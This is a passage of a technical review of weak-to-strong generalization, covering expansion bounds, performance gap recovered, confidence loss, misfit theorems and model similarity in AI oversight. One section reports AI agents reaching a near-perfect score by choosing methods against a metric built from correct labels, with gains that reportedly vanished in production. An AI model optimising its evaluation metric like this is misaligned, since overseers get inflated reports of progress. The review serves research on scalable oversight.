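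| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, *c* | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error, *e* | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement, *D* | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |

The student's figures are from the worst of the five runs, and the bound is the tighter version, with its term for unstable inputs left out. For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, and the student was more accurate than the teacher. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student was slightly less accurate.

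If the figures for each class come from the same run, they also show how many errors the student corrected. Out of 100 labelled negative reviews, it corrected nine or ten of the teacher's 11 errors and made two or three new ones. Out of 100 positive reviews, it corrected 13 or 14 of 33 errors but made 15 or 16 new ones.

The contrast is less clear than it looks in the table. On positive reviews, the student was on average two points more accurate than the teacher over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the gain may have been small or zero. If the average accuracy on negative reviews was 95.5%, the worst error can't have been 4%. At least one run must have had an error of 4.5% or more, which is close to the bound or even beyond it.

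Coverage expansion occurred in both classes. On unlabelled reviews, the worst errors were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, both much better than guessing. The bounds were 37% and 33%, respectively.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion from the teacher's errors to its correct labels, which Wei and colleagues' theory requires. For positive reviews, this expansion was 0.32, but the theory requires more than 0.49. The theory therefore doesn't apply to these reviews when paraphrases are used as neighbours, whereas Lang and colleagues' bound does.

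### How far one experiment goes

The estimate of *c* could be too low, because it uses one generated neighbour per review and may miss others. It could also be too high, because five training runs are unlikely to include the student with the lowest expansion. This second problem matters less for the five students themselves, since the proof for each student uses only the expansion of the set that student gets right. But a student with a different design or different training data might have a different value.

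More seriously, the experiment measured ordinary expansion, not robust expansion. GPT-4 had instructions to insert the right word, so its paraphrases show that a link exists, but not that it has much weight. Lang and colleagues also left unstable inputs out of their calculation. Under the tighter formula, the bound for negative reviews would stay below the teacher's 11% if no more than about a quarter of those reviews were unstable. That margin is comfortable, but it would shrink if robust expansion were lower than 0.848.

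The result agrees with the theory, which is encouraging, but the experiment covered only two classes from one dataset, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The class with more expansion also had far fewer wrong labels, and the experiment can't separate the two influences. Estimating expansion requires correct labels, and anyone who has them could measure the student's accuracy directly. The estimate helps explain a gain, but a developer without correct labels couldn't use it to predict one.

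### Inputs with an easy and a hard cue

Inputs that contain two cues can also link right and wrong labels. Suppose a reviewer writes that a film was horrible and that she kept looking at her watch. The rule labels the review correctly because of "horrible", and a capable student can learn from this example that looking at one's watch suggests a negative review. The student can then recognise a negative review that mentions only the watch. Oh and colleagues' small network learned its hard signals the same way.

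Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call the share of inputs with both cues the overlap density. They adapt Lang and colleagues' bound to inputs that have only the hard cue, where the teacher is unreliable. The adapted bound requires expansion from correctly labelled inputs with both cues to wrongly labelled inputs with only the hard cue. A higher overlap density gives the student more examples with reliable labels from which to learn the hard cue.

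They tested this on 19 text datasets, with the small language model Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and a linear classifier on the representations of Llama 3 8B as the student. The datasets didn't mark which inputs contained which cues, so they had to estimate this. They assumed that an input had only the hard cue if the teacher had low confidence in its label. Among the remaining inputs, they counted those whose representations were most similar to a hard-only input as having both cues. They estimated that about 3,850 of 5,000 Amazon product reviews had both cues, compared with only about 660 of 5,000 examples from PAWS, a paraphrase recognition test.

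Shin and colleagues then varied the proportion of overlapping inputs in training sets of a fixed size. The student generally became more accurate as the proportion rose. It could do worse than its teacher when overlap was scarce or hard to detect. With more overlap, it matched or slightly outperformed the teacher, and in the best cases it was nearly as accurate as the same model trained on correct labels.

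More accurate labels could explain part of this result more simply. The non-overlapping inputs included all those on which the teacher had low confidence, and such labels are more often wrong, so raising the proportion of overlap also raised the proportion of correct labels. The artificial data gives better evidence, because Shin and colleagues knew which cues each input contained. Adding inputs with both cues helped the student on inputs with only the hard cue, but adding inputs with only the easy cue did not, even though their labels were reliable.

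### From labels to free-form answers

More recent work on language models covers parts of this theory. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion to explain how a model can learn from imperfect labels when data are scarce. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) examines agreement between neighbours by giving a model each multiple-choice question in its original wording and as a paraphrase, then comparing the two accuracies. This comparison can understate inconsistency. If paraphrasing turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model was inconsistent on 20% of the questions.

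Correct answers elsewhere in the training data don't always fix a model's errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models were trained repeatedly on their own answers. Their accuracy on the 19-digit problems they had answered wrongly fell further with each round, so training reinforced those errors. The models often still learned to solve harder problems, as long as wrong answers didn't dominate the training data.

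No published work appears to measure expansion for free-form answers. The theory groups inputs by their right answer, which is simple for reviews that are either positive or negative. A request for advice has many good replies, so an experimenter would first need a judge to sort replies into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless. The result would then depend on the judge's mistakes as well as on the choice of paraphrases.

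## Strong students with weak teachers

Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student could correct its teacher's mistakes because it had learned in pretraining which reviews have similar meanings. A large language model starts with far more knowledge, and in 2023 Burns and colleagues measured how much of it a weak teacher's labels can draw out. Their models are now outdated (the largest was the base version of GPT-4), but later researchers still use their design and measure of success.

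### The design and the performance gap recovered

For each task, Burns and colleagues split a set of examples with known answers in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the teacher, on one half with the correct labels, then used it to label the other half. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels. To estimate the ceiling, the accuracy the student could achieve with a perfect teacher, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. The language models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

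The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three accuracies:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the teacher. A positive PGR therefore means that the student outperformed the teacher that produced its labels, not just an earlier version of itself.

A smaller experiment with photographs gives exact figures. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear classifiers on top of two newer networks that had learned from images without any labels:

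| Student network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 42%. It was more accurate than the ResNet-50 student but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. A student can therefore improve a lot on its teacher and still have a low PGR. When the teacher and ceiling are close in accuracy, small random differences also change the PGR a lot.

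### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues made the language tasks by converting 22 public datasets, on subjects such as science, ethics and commonsense reasoning, to yes-or-no questions. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they were many orders of magnitude larger than their teachers. The PGR rose with the size of both models, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.

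The chess students had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Each label was the single move that the teacher considered most probable, so in form this task is the closest to revision fine-tuning, where the label is one written reply. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and more than 40% with teachers not much smaller than their students. For any given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so a student can outperform its teacher and still lose ability through the training.

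In chess, training worked better when model size increased in smaller steps. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which taught a still larger one, which taught the largest student. This raised the PGR, especially for large students. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Reward modelling had the poorest results. A reward model predicts which of two replies people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train assistants. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. They recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more when they were first trained to continue the conversations in the dataset, without information about which replies people preferred. Of the three tasks, reward modelling is the most like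 judging whether a revision improves on its draft, so its low figures are more relevant to self-revision than the higher ones for yes-or-no questions.

### Copying the teacher within one pass

On all three tasks, students without any special protection agreed with their teachers very often, in many cases more often than the teachers were right. For yes-or-no questions, disagreement = *R* + *e* − 2*B*, as given earlier. If the disagreement is smaller than the teacher's error *e*, then *R* must be smaller than 2*B*, so the student shares more than half of its mistakes with its teacher. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the teacher gets 80 right, the student gets 86 right, and they agree on 88. The student then shares 11 of its 14 errors with the teacher. It has corrected nine of the teacher's 20 errors and made three new ones.

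A student can make the same errors as its teacher without copying them, because some questions are hard for both models. Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. In reward modelling, students saw each example only once, yet when a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the end of the data. The student must therefore have learned patterns in the teacher's mistakes that carried over between examples, rather than memorising individual labels.

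Burns and colleagues measured the harm by stopping training when accuracy on correct labels was highest. In reward modelling, this raised the PGR by about 5 points. On the language tasks, where they had trained for two passes, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels was highest on held-out data. Stopping by agreement with the teacher is the best a developer without correct labels could do.

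Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Future models may not share this advantage when people are the teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were not pretrained to imitate small language models, whereas a model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say.

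### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions. The student trains towards a weighted average of the teacher's label, with weight 1 − α, and its own current answer, with weight α. Its own answer counts as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% probability of being correct, and the student gives it 80%. In ordinary training, the target is 0.3, which pulls the student's prediction down. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's prediction stays close to 0.8.

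The weight α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels have the most influence early on, when the student is learning the task. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the most successful cases, the student's agreement with its teacher was lower than its accuracy. By the same formula, this means the student copied fewer than half of the teacher's errors. For smaller students, the confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary training.

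The confidence loss reinforces the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher. The version that Burns and colleagues used also adjusts its threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch count as yes. This requires a task with a few classes of known frequency, which free-form replies don't have.

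Several other remedies failed. Burns and colleagues had the student model rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This should help according to the theory of expansion, but it brought no improvement on the few language datasets they tried. Stronger regularisation did not help significantly either. Keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when the teacher was about 60% accurate, but not when it was 70% to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues did little tuning, so these failures are fairly weak evidence against the methods.

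### The same error rate with different errors

Burns and colleagues also built teachers to make particular kinds of errors. In one experiment, teacher and student were both linear classifiers on a language model's representations of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student learned many of the teacher's errors and was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they replaced these errors with random label flips at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

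They then combined random and systematic errors by adding random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student recovered approximately the teacher's accuracy before the flips. It averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, as the theory of label noise predicts.

Fine-tuned language models were equally sensitive to the kind of error. Three sets of labels had the same error rate, but one had errors on random questions, another had errors on the longest questions, and the third had the mistakes of a real weak model. Students trained on random errors often improved throughout training. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned the weak model's mistakes.

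The most extreme test added a sentence stating the teacher's opinion to every question. The student could then match the teacher's labels by repeating that opinion, which it learned to do. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR was 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

A teacher related to its student may make errors that are particularly hard for the student to correct. *CritICL* (2026) supports this concern. It found that small and large models from the same family had much the same ranking of common failures, while models from different families had less in common. How the similarity of teacher and student limits the gain is a question for the theory of misfit.

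### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. On four of the 25 language datasets, the teacher, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its teacher. The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models or on using a teacher and student from the same model family.

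Attempts to increase the gain were much less successful. The confidence loss was better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it made no difference, a result at least this good would occur only about 1% of the time. But the tests that also accounted for the size of each difference were inconclusive (*p* = 0.08 and 0.14). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at these model sizes. Removing the training examples whose labels looked most suspicious made the results worse.

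EleutherAI also tested a student and teacher of equal strength. After Llama had learned from the weak labels, it relabelled its own training examples, and a fresh copy of Llama trained on the new labels. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve performance, even though the new labels should have been better than the old ones, since the first student was more accurate than the weak teacher. A fresh copy that reproduced the new labels exactly would do no worse than the first student, and one that didn't learn all of that student's errors could do better.

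This experiment is the closest of these to self-training. Its negative result suggests that more accurate labels are not enough for a further gain if they come from a model equal to the student. Noisy Student did produce gains with equal networks, but mostly when training perturbed the student's inputs, and its students also had correct labels for part of their data. The negative result applies most directly to training on drafts that have not been critiqued or rewritten.

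### Weak labels as pointers

Burns and colleagues explain their results by elicitation, the idea that weak labels only have to indicate which of the student's existing abilities to use. For example, if a student can already tell whether a reviewer is satisfied, labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy could be enough to indicate that this is the task.

Some of Burns and colleagues' evidence supports this. On many of the seven language tasks tested, the largest models were about as accurate with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they were after fine-tuning, so they must already have had most of the necessary knowledge. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal representations with correct labels were 72% accurate on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. If the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, the linear classifier reached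 78%, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's representations.

The pretraining data probably contained questions similar to those in the tests, which weakens this evidence. The experiment with photographs doesn't have this problem, because its student networks had never trained on a label. But those students could still use good representations of what the photographs showed.

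EleutherAI compares elicitation to a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is a preference among explanations before any data arrive. The teacher's rule always fits its labels better than the truth does, so the student must start with a preference for the truth. The labels can quickly overwhelm that preference. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, and the student compares two explanations, "the teacher's rule" and "the truth with 20% random errors". Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the teacher's rule by about 1.65 on average. After 20 labels, the factor is about 22,000.

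In practice, the student has to work out the teacher's rule from the labels, which takes longer if the rule is complicated. This fits the experiments with constructed errors, in which students quickly learned to make mistakes on long questions. It also explains why students can learn the right task early in a pass and more of the teacher's errors later.

### When the ability appears in pretraining

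If elicitation explains the gain, a student should not outperform its teacher until pretraining has given it something to elicit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, two open language models. Each checkpoint learned from 4,000 comparisons of replies, labelled by a teacher from the same family with about a billion parameters. The study used two datasets, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness.

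The early checkpoints, including about the first 15 for Pythia, did poorly. Later ones improved until they outperformed the teacher, and then their accuracy fluctuated around a stable level. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, which suggests an abrupt change, but they also write that performance "progressively improves". It is clearer that the ability depends on pretraining than that it appears suddenly.

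Even this dependence is weak evidence for elicitation in particular, because almost any theory would predict that an early checkpoint fails. It has as many parameters as the finished model, but it has learned very little and isn't stronger than its teacher in any useful sense.

A more specific test used linear classifiers trained on correct labels to measure how well each checkpoint already represented the right answers. Over the first 50 checkpoints, this measure accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy. The model's general loss on evaluation data accounted for 26% to 45%, and was a slightly better predictor in one of the four comparisons. However, Yao and colleagues describe their students as linear classifiers on a frozen network, so the students differ from the test classifiers mainly in whether their training labels are correct. A close relationship between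 the two is therefore partly built into the design.

The mathematical model treats the correct answer, the teacher and the student as directions in a space with many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost perpendicular to the correct one, and on hard tasks it can't learn the correct direction even from correct labels. Pretraining starts the student closer, and the teacher's labels can then move it closer still. The proof guarantees this improvement only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the task, but simulations suggest that about 50 degrees is often close enough.

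In one simulation, the teacher's direction was 60 degrees away from the correct one. The successful students started within about 46 degrees, so they were better than their teacher before they trained on any of its labels. But in another simulation, a student that started slightly further away than its teacher still overtook it at a suitable learning rate. Weak labels can therefore improve on a good starting point. In these simulations, too, long training brought the students back towards the teacher's level.

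*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a more detailed account of elicitation in a small artificial network. Pretraining has narrowed down the possible directions for each task but hasn't identified the right one. The student finds it by training on the teacher's labels, and the number of examples it needs depends on the size of the narrowed space, not the size of the full input. In the paper's simulation, inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the narrowed space had 128. Many of the relevant units in the student reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 would be perfect.

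Awano and Suzuki use "surpass" to mean that the student learns the teacher's task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the teacher doesn't have. Their proof doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher on that task, and the teacher's error limits how close the student can get to the right direction. Their analysis is good support for the idea that weak labels can point a student to knowledge it already has, but it doesn't explain why a student would correct the labels.

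### Pointing to the wrong feature

A weak teacher's labels can also depend on something that merely accompanies the right answer. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may rely partly on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses how the share of unusual photographs, such as cows in deserts, affects the student.

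In their model, both networks can represent the task, but the student represents it more efficiently and depends less on the background. Suppose 5% of the teacher's training photographs are unusual. If 5% of the photographs it labels for the student are also unusual, the student outperforms the teacher once it has enough labels. If 40% are unusual instead, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares, so giving the student a more balanced set of photographs can reduce the gain if the teacher didn't train on a similar set.

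Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student again, on only the examples it had become most confident about. This worked across ten pairs of models on image benchmarks, without information about which photographs were unusual. They didn't test it on written replies.

### Automated research on the problem

In 2026 Anthropic gave this research problem to its own models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers first spent seven days improving four promising published methods. They reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat dataset, with Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen 3-4B-Base as the student. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem with a shared forum and access to an evaluation server. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of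 work, the copies reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

A PGR of 0.97 would mean that the weak labels were almost as useful as correct ones. But calculating a PGR requires correct labels, so agents that choose between methods by PGR are using those labels indirectly. A developer with only a weak teacher can't choose methods this way. Methods found this way may also suit one dataset and one pair of models better than others. The Decoder states in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

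## How disagreement with the teacher becomes a gain

A developer doesn't need correct labels to measure how far a student disagrees with its teacher. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the student's gain is at least as large as this disagreement, which they call the misfit.

### The misfit theorem

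The theorem is about predicting numbers, such as rents. The teacher's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the truth, and the student's error has the same definition. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. From the rules available to it, the student chooses the one with the smallest misfit. If that set of rules is convex and contains the truth, then

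student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

For example, if the teacher's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

A set of rules is convex if every weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set. The linear rules on a fixed list of features form a convex set, so the condition holds for a student that trains only the last layer of a network.

The proof is geometric. Each rule can be represented as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their predictions. The rules available to the student form a straight line that contains the truth, and the teacher is a point off that line. The student is the point on the line nearest to the teacher, so the segment between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is the sum of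 the other two squared distances. In the example, 0.25 = 0.10 + 0.15.

If the road has an end, the student may do better than the bound. Suppose the truth is on the road, 0.2 before its end, and the teacher is 0.2 past the end and 0.3 to one side. The teacher's error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The student moves to the point on the road nearest the teacher, which is the end, so the misfit is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The theorem's upper bound on the student's error is 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.12, but the student's actual error is 0.2² = 0.04.

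The general proof writes *g* for the truth, *w* for the teacher's predictions and *s* for the student's, and expands the teacher's error:

mean (*w* − *g*)² = mean (*s* − *g*)² + mean (*s* − *w*)² + 2 × mean (*g* − *s*)(*s* − *w*).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, mixing a little of the truth into the student's rule would give a rule closer to the teacher's. The set of rules available to the student is convex, so it contains that mixture, and the student's rule wouldn't have been the closest one. Dropping the last term gives the theorem.

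### The same misfit with a different truth

The rent example shows what happens when the conditions fail. Its inputs are a flat's size, with a variance of 9, and its distance from a letterbox, with a variance of 1. Suppose the teacher's coefficients are 0.8 for size and 2 for distance. It labels an unlimited number of flats, and the student fits those labels without any penalty:

| True coefficients | Inputs the student can use | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
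|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Size only | 4.36 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 0 | Both | 4.36 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1 and 2 | Size only | 0.36 | 4 | 4.36 |

In the top row, the student can't express the teacher's mistake about letterboxes, so it drops that mistake, and its gain equals the misfit. It keeps the mistake about size, which it can express. In the middle row, the student can reproduce its teacher exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

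In the bottom row, the distance is from a noisy road instead of a letterbox, and it does raise the rent. The teacher was right about it, and the student loses 4 by ignoring it. The teacher's labels and the student's predictions are the same as in the top row, so measuring the misfit between them can't distinguish the gain from the loss. Telling them apart requires some reason to believe that the student's rules include the truth, or come close to it. A more flexible student is more likely to satisfy this condition, but it is also more likely to be able to copy its teacher.

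How close is close enough? Let ε be the mean squared difference between the truth and the best rule the student could have learned. For a linear student, the same geometry gives

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2√(misfit × ε).

An ε of 0.01 raises the limit in the earlier example from 0.15 to 0.21. If ε is a quarter of the misfit or more, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. Charikar and colleagues prove a version for all convex classes that also allows for a limited number of labels. The error terms this adds shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

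### Measuring gain against misfit

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial tasks with a two-layer teacher and an eight-layer student. Both networks had learned their features from related tasks, and only their last layers were trained on the new ones. Across 100 tasks, the student's gain over its teacher was almost exactly equal to the misfit. When they swapped the networks' roles, the student did worse than its teacher by about the size of the misfit, as in the bottom row of the rent table.

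The eight-layer student did worse than its smaller teacher when Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network needed more data to learn good features, and without them, disagreeing with the teacher made its predictions worse.

They also predicted properties of real molecules, such as solubility, using three datasets and eight teachers of different sizes. They say the misfit accurately predicts the gain here too, but their averages support this less well. In all 24 combinations, the student's error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. This difference was negative in several cases, and a squared error can't be negative, so the extra error terms must have been substantial. The difference was still useful for ranking students. On two of the three datasets, the student with the smallest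 difference also had the smallest error. But calculating the difference requires the teacher's true error, and therefore some correct labels.

### From squared errors to probabilities

The theorem doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no answers, because the average of "yes" and "no" is neither. Simple counting shows what changes. Every disagreement is either a correction or a new mistake, so

gain = disagreement − 2 × new mistakes.

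In the earlier example of 100 questions, the student corrected nine of its teacher's errors and made three new ones. It therefore disagreed with the teacher on 12 questions but got only six more right. The gain equals the number of disagreements only if the student makes no new mistakes.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to models that predict probabilities. It measures error by cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The misfit is now the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the student's class is again convex and contains the true probabilities, the student's cross-entropy is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

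However, the KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and the proof needs the opposite order from ordinary training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 50% and the student gives it 99%. The divergence is 1.61 in the ordinary order but only 0.64 in the proof's order, which therefore penalizes the student less for being confident where its teacher is undecided. Fine-tuning on text that a teacher wrote uses the ordinary order, so this guarantee does not cover it.

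The usual classifiers do not form a convex class either. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of *k* classifiers on the same features, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows. In their experiments on text and images, the misfit already described the gain well with *k* = 100.

A student can have a lower cross-entropy than its teacher and still be less accurate. A teacher that assigns 51% probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question has a cross-entropy of 0.67, but it is always right if it picks the more probable answer. A student that assigns the right answer 95% probability on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the other has a much lower cross-entropy, 0.14, but its accuracy is only 90%.

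### Shared and unshared errors

In the rent example, the student keeps the teacher's error in an input they both use but drops the error in an input that only the teacher uses. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of each kind of error remains when the number of labels is limited. Their teacher and student can both represent the task almost perfectly, so the teacher's errors come mainly from noise in the small set of labels it trained on.

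In their illustration, the teacher recognises a car's make by the design of the body, and the student recognises it by the logo. The teacher's mistakes depend on details of the design. Cars with the same logo come in many designs, so for the student these mistakes average out like random label noise.

Suppose the teacher's features span *t* independent directions and the student's span *s*, with roughly *q* directions in common. Under the assumption that the features follow a normal distribution, the student's noise error after training on *N* teacher labels is the following share of the teacher's:

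*q*/*t* + (*s*/*N*)(1 − *q*/*t*).

The student inherits all of the shared part, *q*/*t*, however many labels the teacher supplies. The unshared part shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. In the top row of the rent table, the student uses one direction, so with 100 flats about a hundredth of the letterbox error, or 0.04, would remain.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations with 200 directions for the teacher and 100 for the student. For these sizes, the formula gives the following shares of the teacher's noise error:

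| Directions in common | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

If the student shared all 200 of its teacher's directions, the figure would be 100% in every column.

The simulations agreed with the formula but also showed limits to the gain. With 90 shared directions, the student outperformed its teacher but did worse than the same student trained directly on the teacher's small set of original labels. When noise was low enough to matter only about as much as the limits of the models' features, the student could fail to outperform its teacher.

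Dong and colleagues then had models estimate people's ages from photographs, using one student and five teachers. The student tended to recover more of the performance gap from teachers that shared a smaller fraction of their directions with it. It also recovered more when they added random noise to the original age labels. These results match the theory's predictions, although five teachers from one family of networks are a small sample.

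### Similarity before training

The misfit is known only after the student has trained. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the similarity between the teacher and student before this training predicts the gain. They paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used, with the same confidence loss.

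Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure of similarity corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 80% and 75%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.

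Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers (correlation −0.85). But they measured gains relative to the student's own accuracy before training, which was often low because the student had not yet learned the task. A student that starts by guessing has a similarity near zero and a lot to gain from almost any teacher. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, the correlation fell to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Similarity then accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% of the variation before.

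On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% after, while their teachers' accuracy was 79.2%. The trained students therefore beat their teachers by 3.3 points, which is less than half of their 7.4-point gain.

Goel and colleagues also looked for knowledge that students had gained from their teachers, as distinct from knowledge the students already had and the labels brought out. They compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels. On questions that the copy got wrong and the teacher got right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. They attribute this entirely to the teacher's knowledge, which seems too strong, because guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50% and two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. The better evidence for the student's own knowledge is that the student was right on 71.9% of the questions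 that the teacher got wrong and the copy got right.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that a student gains more because it differs from its teacher. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its teacher without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for doing so. If the relationship is causal, such gains may become harder to achieve as models improve, because among the 130 language models they studied, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

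### How far a student can go

A large misfit can bring a large gain, but the teacher's error limits that gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The teacher is a small network trained on unlimited correct data, so its error comes only from its size. The student is a much larger network that trains on the teacher's labels and stops early. It can outperform its teacher without pretraining, but its error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. If the teacher is only slightly better than chance, the student can't reach a small error. The paper also proves this limit for many other models, including students with better features from pretraining.

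An October 2026 paper, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, shows that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's can't fall below 0.81, but if the teacher's is 0.01, the student's could in principle fall to 0.0001.

A teacher with an error of 0.25 shows where the square comes from. If the teacher fits the truth as well as its features allow, its predictions consist of 75% of the truth plus spurious patterns with a mean square of 0.1875. The missing quarter of the truth contributes 0.25² = 0.0625 to the teacher's error, and the spurious patterns contribute the rest. At best, the student learns the 75% of the truth and none of the spurious patterns. It can't restore the missing quarter, because this kind of training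 can shrink the patterns in the labels but never enlarge them. The student's error is then 0.0625 and its misfit is 0.1875, which add up to the teacher's error of 0.25, as in the misfit theorem.

The student can come within a constant factor of this limit if the truth has a single level of complexity, the teacher is large enough to learn it, and training stops at the right time. The proof assumes the networks behave like a simpler Gaussian model, an assumption that simulations support. If the teacher is too small, its error stays near 1 and so does the student's. If the student trains indefinitely, it ends up with the teacher's error. If the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the patterns may need different stopping times, so the best possible improvement can be smaller.

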